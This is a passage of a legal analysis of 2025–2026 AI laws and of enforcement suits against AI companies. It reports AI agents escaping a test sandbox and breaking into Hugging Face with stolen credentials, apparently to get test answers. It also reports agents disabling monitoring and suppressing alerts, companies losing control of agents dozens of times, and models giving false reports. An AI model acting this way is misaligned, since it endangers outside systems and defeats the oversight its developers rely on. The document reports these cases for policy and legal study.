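SB 1119, a 2026 California law, requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits for chatbots that minors use. It lets "[a] child who suffers an actual harm", or a parent acting for the child, sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that no other AI or privacy bill from that session created a private right to sue, and that legislators narrowed an existing one in an older wiretapping law. California's legislators seem to accept private suits when the victims are children, but otherwise they mostly prefer public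 enforcers.

### Automated decisions in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats people because of traits such as race, age or disability. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A business had a defence if it found and fixed a problem while following a recognized risk-management standard.

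Legislators replaced the act in 2026, before it took effect, with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. It focuses on telling people when automated technology will "materially influence" such a decision, explaining unfavourable results and letting people ask for human review. Enforcement stays with the attorney general.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "materially influence". California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 instead bars employers from relying "solely" on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. An employer might avoid that law by having a manager approve each dismissal, even if the manager never disagrees with the software. Colorado's wording closes that gap but could cover much ordinary software.

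Texas has a narrower law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026. It mainly bans building or using AI systems for harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or crime, discriminating unlawfully or producing child sexual abuse images. Evidence that a system affects one group worse than another does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Texas also bans social scoring by government agencies.

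Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, and must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company did not cure, and up to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured. Because a bad purpose is hard to prove and the cure period lets most defendants avoid a penalty, under-enforcement is more likely in Texas than scope creep. The attorney general can still use the law to demand documents from a company without suing it.

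### Intimate images

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any copies they can reasonably find. The Justice Department prosecutes the crime, and the FTC enforces the removal duty.

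Congress defined the crime carefully, with exceptions for matters such as law enforcement and medical treatment, but put fewer protections into the removal process. Anyone requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The act sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. Platforms are immune from liability if they remove too much in good faith, but risk an FTC case if they remove too little.

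President Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but a public figure could use the process against an unflattering satirical image, and a cautious platform might remove it without checking whether the act covers it. As with section 1201, a count of court cases would miss most such uses.

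### The European Union's act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers far more than any American AI law, and its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights as well as supporting innovation.

Its bans have applied since February 2025. The original list covers harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, social scoring, predicting crime purely from someone's personality or profile, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data. It also covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Some bans have an identifiable target, such as the ban on scraping faces, which exactly describes how Clearview AI built the database that led to the Illinois suit.

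Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, help the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for safety, reducing risks, maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

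The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Fines can reach the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and the higher of €15 million or 3 percent for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. A model provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million for a violation, compared with a limit of $1 million in California. People can complain to national authorities but cannot sue for damages under the act itself.

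The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026. When it opened an investigation that January into sexualized images from X's chatbot Grok, it used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They have also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

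| Law | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only by whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois frontier law | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
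| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | No |
| Texas TRAIGA | January 2026 | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025, with removals from May 2026 | Justice Department and FTC | Three years in prison, or civil penalties for platforms | No |
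| EU AI Act | In stages, 2025 to 2028 | AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No |

### Which phrases could stretch?

The history of "authorization" and "each violation" suggests looking in the AI laws for phrases that an ambitious enforcer could apply to conduct legislators did not have in mind.

| Phrase | A reading near the purpose | A reading far from it |
|---|---|---|
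| "Catastrophic risk" (California, New York) | A model can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen | An office agent might ignore a user's instruction to stop and delete data worth more than $1 billion |
| "Critical safety incident" (California, New York) | A model secretly disables the system that monitors it and then seeks access to dangerous tools | A coding model falsely reports to its developer that it ran a safety check |
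| "Materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk (California, New York) | A company announces that a model passed its weapons tests when it failed | A chief executive calls the company's safety work the best in the industry |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado) | A landlord rejects every applicant to whom the software gives a low score | A landlord reads an AI summary of references that he also reads in full |
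| "Companion chatbot" (California) | An app sells users a virtual girlfriend | A language tutor remembers a pupil's name and asks about her weekend |
| Manipulation that causes "significant harm" (EU) | A talking toy pushes a child to do something dangerous | A shop's recommendations lead customers to spend more than they can afford |

The definition of catastrophic risk is hard to apply broadly because it sets numerical thresholds and requires the harm to come from a single incident. Harm to fifty users in fifty separate conversations would not count. The incident definition is similarly limited. A model that deceives its developer triggers the reporting duty only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which would exclude most false reports that coding models make about their work.

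The ban on misleading statements is easier to extend. A company can break it without hurting anyone, and the enforcer can start from a public statement, such as an interview or a blog post. State attorneys general have long sued companies for deceiving consumers, so a case about a false safety claim would be familiar to their staff. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect most optimistic claims, but a company might have to hand over internal emails to prove its good faith. An attorney general who disliked a company could find an investigation worthwhile even without expecting to win.

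SB 53 directs courts to read it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". An enforcer could cite this clause to support a broad reading, but the law's stated purposes concern catastrophic risk and transparency, so the clause is also a reason to reject a suit about something else.

The definition of "companion chatbot" is also broad, though some of the breadth may be intended. Teenagers have confided in general-purpose assistants as well as in apps sold as companions, and companies could easily avoid a definition that depended on marketing. These reasons don't apply to the language tutor.

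### Proposals after the summer's break-ins

The frontier laws fit the events of summer 2026 badly. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its own developer. When an OpenAI model left its test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, the victim was another company, so OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it did not have to report the break-in. Legislators had limited the definition to avoid burdening developers with incidents that caused no serious harm, but AI-enabled hacking and loss of control were two of the three dangers they named in the findings.

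OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported on 22 August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*.

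*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed, but the company now lists it among the laws it has supported. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis listed OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent, though it recorded objections from several technology trade groups. OpenAI says it has already expanded its monitoring, so the change it is requesting would probably cost it less than it would cost rivals that have not.

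SB 53 already covers models before release to some extent. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and the protection of unreleased weights from theft. But the company doesn't have to promise continuous monitoring. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼*, notes that an amendment would still have to settle which signals count as a potential serious incident, who interprets them and when a company must act. If legislators added a monitoring duty but kept the current definition of an incident, companies would mostly be watching for events that kill people or cause enormous losses.

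On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed a rule that more closely fit what had happened. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called on governments to require prompt written notice to any organization whose security controls a model circumvents "without authorization" during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The duty would apply without any minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and encouraged states to adopt similar laws in the meantime.

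Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027. Its remit covers the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to address that definition without the department's advice.

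Lehane's proposal uses the phrase that caused most of the trouble under the CFAA, but it also requires that a model get past another organization's security controls. Courts spent years trying to read that limit into the CFAA.

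## What has been enforced against AI companies so far?

Government lawyers have used older, general laws against AI companies far more often than AI-specific laws. Since 2024, states have brought at least 13 actions under consumer protection, privacy or nuisance law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought at least 11 cases involving AI under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices.

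| Law | In force | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software | Since July 2023 | Two complaints and one city survey of 32 companies in the first two years |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | At least one conviction, and reminder letters to platforms |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A nonprofit's complaint, which OpenAI disputes |
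| California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously | Since January 2026 | At least one private suit relies on it |
| State consumer, privacy and nuisance laws | Mostly for decades | At least 13 state actions |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | For decades | At least 11 FTC cases |

Timing explains part of the difference. The New York and Illinois frontier laws and Colorado's law on automated decisions do not apply until January 2027, so nobody can have broken them yet. Local Law 144 already applies, so timing does not explain its weak enforcement.

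### Three years of a hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a company that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $547,000.

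The department's rules made the law easy to avoid. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) measured what a job applicant would see. Its 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found that 18 (about 5 percent) had posted a bias audit and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice about the tool. A missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law, since the employer may have no such tool or may have concluded that the rules don't cover it. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell whether such an employer is complying.

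Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An employer with that result has a good reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it as evidence. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

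In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city department that enforces the law received two complaints about these tools from July 2023 to June 2025. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75 percent of them. The department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

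The auditors counted potential violations and did not establish that each company's tool fell within the rules. Even so, the wording of the rules alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1 and 17, since both sides applied the same rules to the same companies. The reliance on complaints is a more basic problem, because most rejected applicants learn that software scored them only if the employer gives the required notice. An employer that gives no notice therefore also keeps the people most likely to report it from finding out.

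### Intimate images

In April 2026 a man in Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He pleaded guilty to publishing AI-generated sexual images of real people, along with cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. His conduct was very close to what Congress set out to punish, but he was a user of AI tools, and the case put no obligation on the companies that made them.

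Before the platforms' removal duty took effect in May 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to large platforms to remind them of it.

In January 2026, four months before that date, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, were generating sexualized images of women and children. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent xAI, Grok's developer, a letter demanding that it stop. He relied on state law because the federal removal duty was not yet in force.

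### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI had said it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting on aims of its own, and OpenAI released the model without them.

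OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with the capacity to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for that capacity, but judged from indirect tests that the model lacked it.

The dispute is about a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. A court would have to decide whether a company may rely on its own interpretation of an unclear promise, or whether the public's reasonable reading counts. If courts accept the company's interpretation whenever the wording is vague, vague frameworks become even safer for companies. Some critics also asked why OpenAI hadn't corrected the ambiguity before releasing the model.

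A nonprofit cannot sue for SB 53's penalty, so the Midas Project could only bring its case to the attorney general and the press. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and the suit it eventually filed against OpenAI concerned a different event.

### False claims about AI products

The FTC's AI cases are mostly about advertising. In September 2024 it announced five at once. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Three others were against sellers of online businesses that supposedly used AI to earn buyers an easy income.

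Later cases followed the same pattern. The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sold AI security scanners to schools, exaggerated their ability to detect weapons. Workado claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate, but its accuracy was 53 percent in tests on general text. The agency also pursued IntelliVision over claims that its facial recognition was free of bias, accessiBe over a tool for making websites accessible, and Air AI over software sold as a replacement for sales staff. None of these cases required an AI law, since claims like these would be deceptive for any product.

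Two cases went beyond advertising. In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years. It alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The other case, the fifth of those announced in September 2024, was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC argued that Rytr gave others the means to deceive, though it had not shown that Rytr itself posted fake reviews.

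Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in the Rytr case. After he became chairman, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, saying that the original complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. A change of leadership was enough to reverse the order, though no court had narrowed the law and Congress had not amended it. The Justice Department's policy on charging hackers could be reversed the same way.

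### What the states have sued over

In September 2024, Texas reached one of the first state settlements with a company selling generative AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarized patients' conditions for their doctors, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Texas did not yet have an AI law that covered the case, and Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged under the state's consumer protection law that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

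Massachusetts used its consumer protection law to pursue alleged discrimination by software, which Local Law 144 and Colorado's original act were written to stop. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations that its AI underwriting model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest did not admit the allegations. The state didn't need a special statute or have to depend on applicants noticing the software.

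On 8 January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that its companion chatbots had exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Attorney General Russell Coleman brought one claim under the state's new privacy law, which had been in force for eight days, and others under its much older consumer protection law. The privacy law normally gives a company 30 days to fix a violation before the state sues, so Character.AI may be able to challenge that claim on timing. The consumer protection claims don't have this problem, and they can cover what the company did in earlier years.

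Florida's Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices act and common law. According to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while the company assures users that it is safe, and that it collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reviewing chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

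Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share large identical passages and the same counsel. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide.

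The states also say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety. They cite its nonprofit origins, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They object that some models flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. Bernard and Hendrix trace much of this argument to the states' earlier claims against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026.

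The count of 13 state actions therefore overstates the number of separate decisions behind them, which is six if the eight coordinated suits count as one. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it. No court has yet ruled on whether the states' allegations are true.

The October suits went beyond chatbots. Montana added a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so Iowa sued over the summer's break-ins a month before California did.

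### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in in September. At the end of the month, his office subpoenaed OpenAI and continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quoted him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 November he sued only OpenAI, naming its foundation and its operating company as defendants.

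Both sides accept that in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and that agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

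The state says about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed.

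They also allege that this was one of many failures. Agents allegedly reached foreign government databases holding health information, and at one point gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state made most of these allegations "on information and belief", which usually means that a plaintiff expects to prove them later, but the figure of 80 comes from the company's reported admission.

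The state's accusation that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting on them is weaker than it sounds. A developer has a good reason to do this, because testing a model trained to refuse hacking requests will not show how well it can hack. SB 53 itself requires large developers to assess such dangers. The better complaint is that a model without safeguards needs stronger containment and someone monitoring it, and that OpenAI publicly claimed to provide both.

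#### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, though the body of the complaint could still rely on a violation of that law. The remedies suggest that the state is not suing directly under SB 53. The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant. Xinhua's list of the demands does not include SB 53's own penalty. SB 53 is therefore at most a supporting part of the case.

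SB 53 would fit some of the allegations. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the duty to follow a published framework, the subject of the Midas Project's complaint in February. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were deceiving OpenAI outside a test, that comes close to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, although the state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

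SB 53's reporting rules would be hard to use against OpenAI for its slowness in July to learn of the attack. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that, besides the 15-day deadline, a developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent. Under the enacted law, both periods start when the developer discovers the problem, so OpenAI did not miss a deadline merely by learning of the attack days late. The law also does not clearly punish a company for failing to notice a problem.

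#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had responded to the break-in by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

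The state particularly disputes that last point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The company's refusal to describe every incident may be why the state sued so soon, since a plaintiff can ask a judge to force the company to hand over documents.

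Pusateri is right that other companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. This helps OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though a common practice can still be unfair. It helps less against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised. Unequal treatment is also a weak defence in court, because judges rarely question a prosecutor's choice of defendant.

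#### Can a nuisance law cover software tests?

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares. The classic examples are blocked roads and foul smells. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, repeats the accusation that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

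That word reflects an earlier California case, in which ten cities and counties used nuisance law against companies that had sold lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability because the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. OpenAI was more directly involved in its alleged harm than the paint makers were in theirs, since its own agents carried out the attack while running on its own computers. But the lead paint was already in thousands of homes, while the state's main concern about OpenAI is that its agents could escape again.

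Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not reach the marketing of a lawful product. The nuisance claim stretches older law further from its original target than the deception claim does. If the judge rejects the nuisance claim, the deception claim can still continue.

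### Private suits over the same events

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought the first suit over the Hugging Face attack, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST sued on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the suit tries to counter the obvious defense that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a suit on the ground that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

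This suit is one of the first uses of an AI-specific law in court. That law has no penalty of its own, but it removes a defence from older kinds of suit. LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The computer crime law lets owners and lessees of computers or data sue if they suffered a loss, so LASST will probably have to show a loss of its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

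In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mainly alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. It also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is about a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

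The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups' fears about extinction do not meet that requirement, and the defendants will probably raise this first. Still, the suit shows how far a general statute can stretch when plaintiffs want to stop an industry. A judge would decide under a law on business practices whether frontier development may continue, a question California's legislature answered differently when it chose to require disclosure.

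Families are also suing over chatbots. The advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more cases against OpenAI in October. About a dozen cases came before these, and many of those are now proceeding together in a California court.

### Why enforcers reach for older laws

SB 53 was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so timing did not prevent Bonta from using it. He more likely chose the unfair competition law for its remedies. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty, while the unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to change its conduct and return what it took. Bonta mostly wants such orders, since a $1 million fine would hardly trouble OpenAI.

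The smaller penalty can also produce the larger total because, as under the Illinois biometric law, the total depends more on how violations are counted than on the amount charged for each. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 incidents would cost $400,000. But if the violation is a misleading statement, a court can count each person it reached as a separate violation. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted more than 240,000 violations from the company's marketing materials and other communications, at $1,250 each, for a total of $302 million.

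Deception is also easier to prove under the unfair competition law, because the state has to show only that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company intended this or that anyone relied on the statement. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is narrower and allows a good-faith defence. Courts have spent decades deciding what counts as deceptive, but none has yet interpreted "catastrophic risk". An office that wants to win its first AI case has little reason to rely on an untested definition.

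Enforcers also rely on older laws because some of the conduct happened before 2026. California's unfair competition law allows suits over conduct from the previous four years, so the state can use assurances that OpenAI gave before SB 53 existed. Florida's investigation concerns a shooting in April 2025, and Texas settled with Pieces more than a year before its own AI law took effect. This reason will matter less as the new laws age, but the difference in remedies will remain unless legislators change it.

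The older laws also have a drawback, because they do not specify what safeguards an AI developer should have. Each case therefore turns into an argument about what was reasonable. A published framework could supply the missing standard. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, combined old and new laws in 2024 when he sued 16 websites that turn photographs of women into fake nudes. He alleged violations of laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images, and used the unfair competition law to join these claims in one case. If Bonta or his successors use SB 53 in the same way, counting the suits filed directly under it will miss much of its effect, just as counting charges under the 2018 sex trafficking law missed the prosecutions that relied on older crimes.

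European regulators also used an existing law. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for building a database of scraped faces. The AI Act's ban on such scraping took effect five months later.

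## Will courts and Congress narrow the AI laws before they are used?

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, 35 years after Congress adopted the wording at issue and about two decades after employers began using it against departing staff. Opponents of AI laws have acted much sooner. By the end of November 2026, a judge had struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, an appeals court had blocked Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, and Colorado had repealed its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. So far, early attacks on AI laws have stopped them more often than narrowed them.

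### Suing before anyone enforces the law

In a pre-enforcement challenge, a person or company that a law threatens asks a judge to forbid enforcement before it begins. The defendant is usually the state's attorney general. States themselves are generally immune from such suits, but the Supreme Court decided in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that plaintiffs could sue the responsible official instead.

The plaintiff needs a real stake in the dispute, called standing. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the plaintiff must plan to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement. Suppose an attorney general had promised to use the drone law against people who film farms. Animal-welfare campaigners with a flight planned for next month could sue, because filming is arguably a form of speech. A man who wanted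 to film sunbathers could not, because he has no constitutional right to spy on them.

A full case can take years, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement in the meantime. They must show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour them. Courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, which gives companies a reason to describe AI laws as restrictions on speech. Getting a whole law struck down is harder, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. Huang and Green lost under a similar test when they challenged section 1201.

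Early lawsuits do little to stop a law from being applied more widely than legislators intended, because the people who sue early are mostly its intended targets. A chatbot company can tell that a chatbot law is aimed at it, but when Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, a salesman had no reason to think that a hacking law might one day cover his customer list. In one exception, *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles challenged the CFAA in 2016. The judge dismissed the case in 2020, more than 30 years after the act passed, because he concluded that it did not cover breaches of terms of service.

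Early challenges are also weakest against laws that private plaintiffs enforce, such as the Illinois biometric act, because private suits are hard to block in advance. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court mostly refused to let clinics challenge a Texas abortion law that private parties enforced, because there were few officials to sue. A chatbot company would have the same difficulty challenging California's companion chatbot law, which injured users enforce.

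### Must companies describe their training data?

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must cover details such as the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta shortly before the law took effect. According to *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026), the company bases its challenge on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

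The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and a trade secret can count as property. xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because nobody else knows what is in them, and calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would give away more. xAI's claim is stronger for older models, because the law covers models released since 2022, when no developer could have expected to have to publish a summary.

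xAI also complains of vagueness, since the statute doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. But this argument works against the one about trade secrets. If the law is loose enough to be vague, a company can probably comply by revealing very little.

The free speech claim could have the widest effect. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government can usually require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants courts to limit that rule to advertising that might deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and ordinary disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment. He thinks xAI is making the argument mainly for appeals courts.

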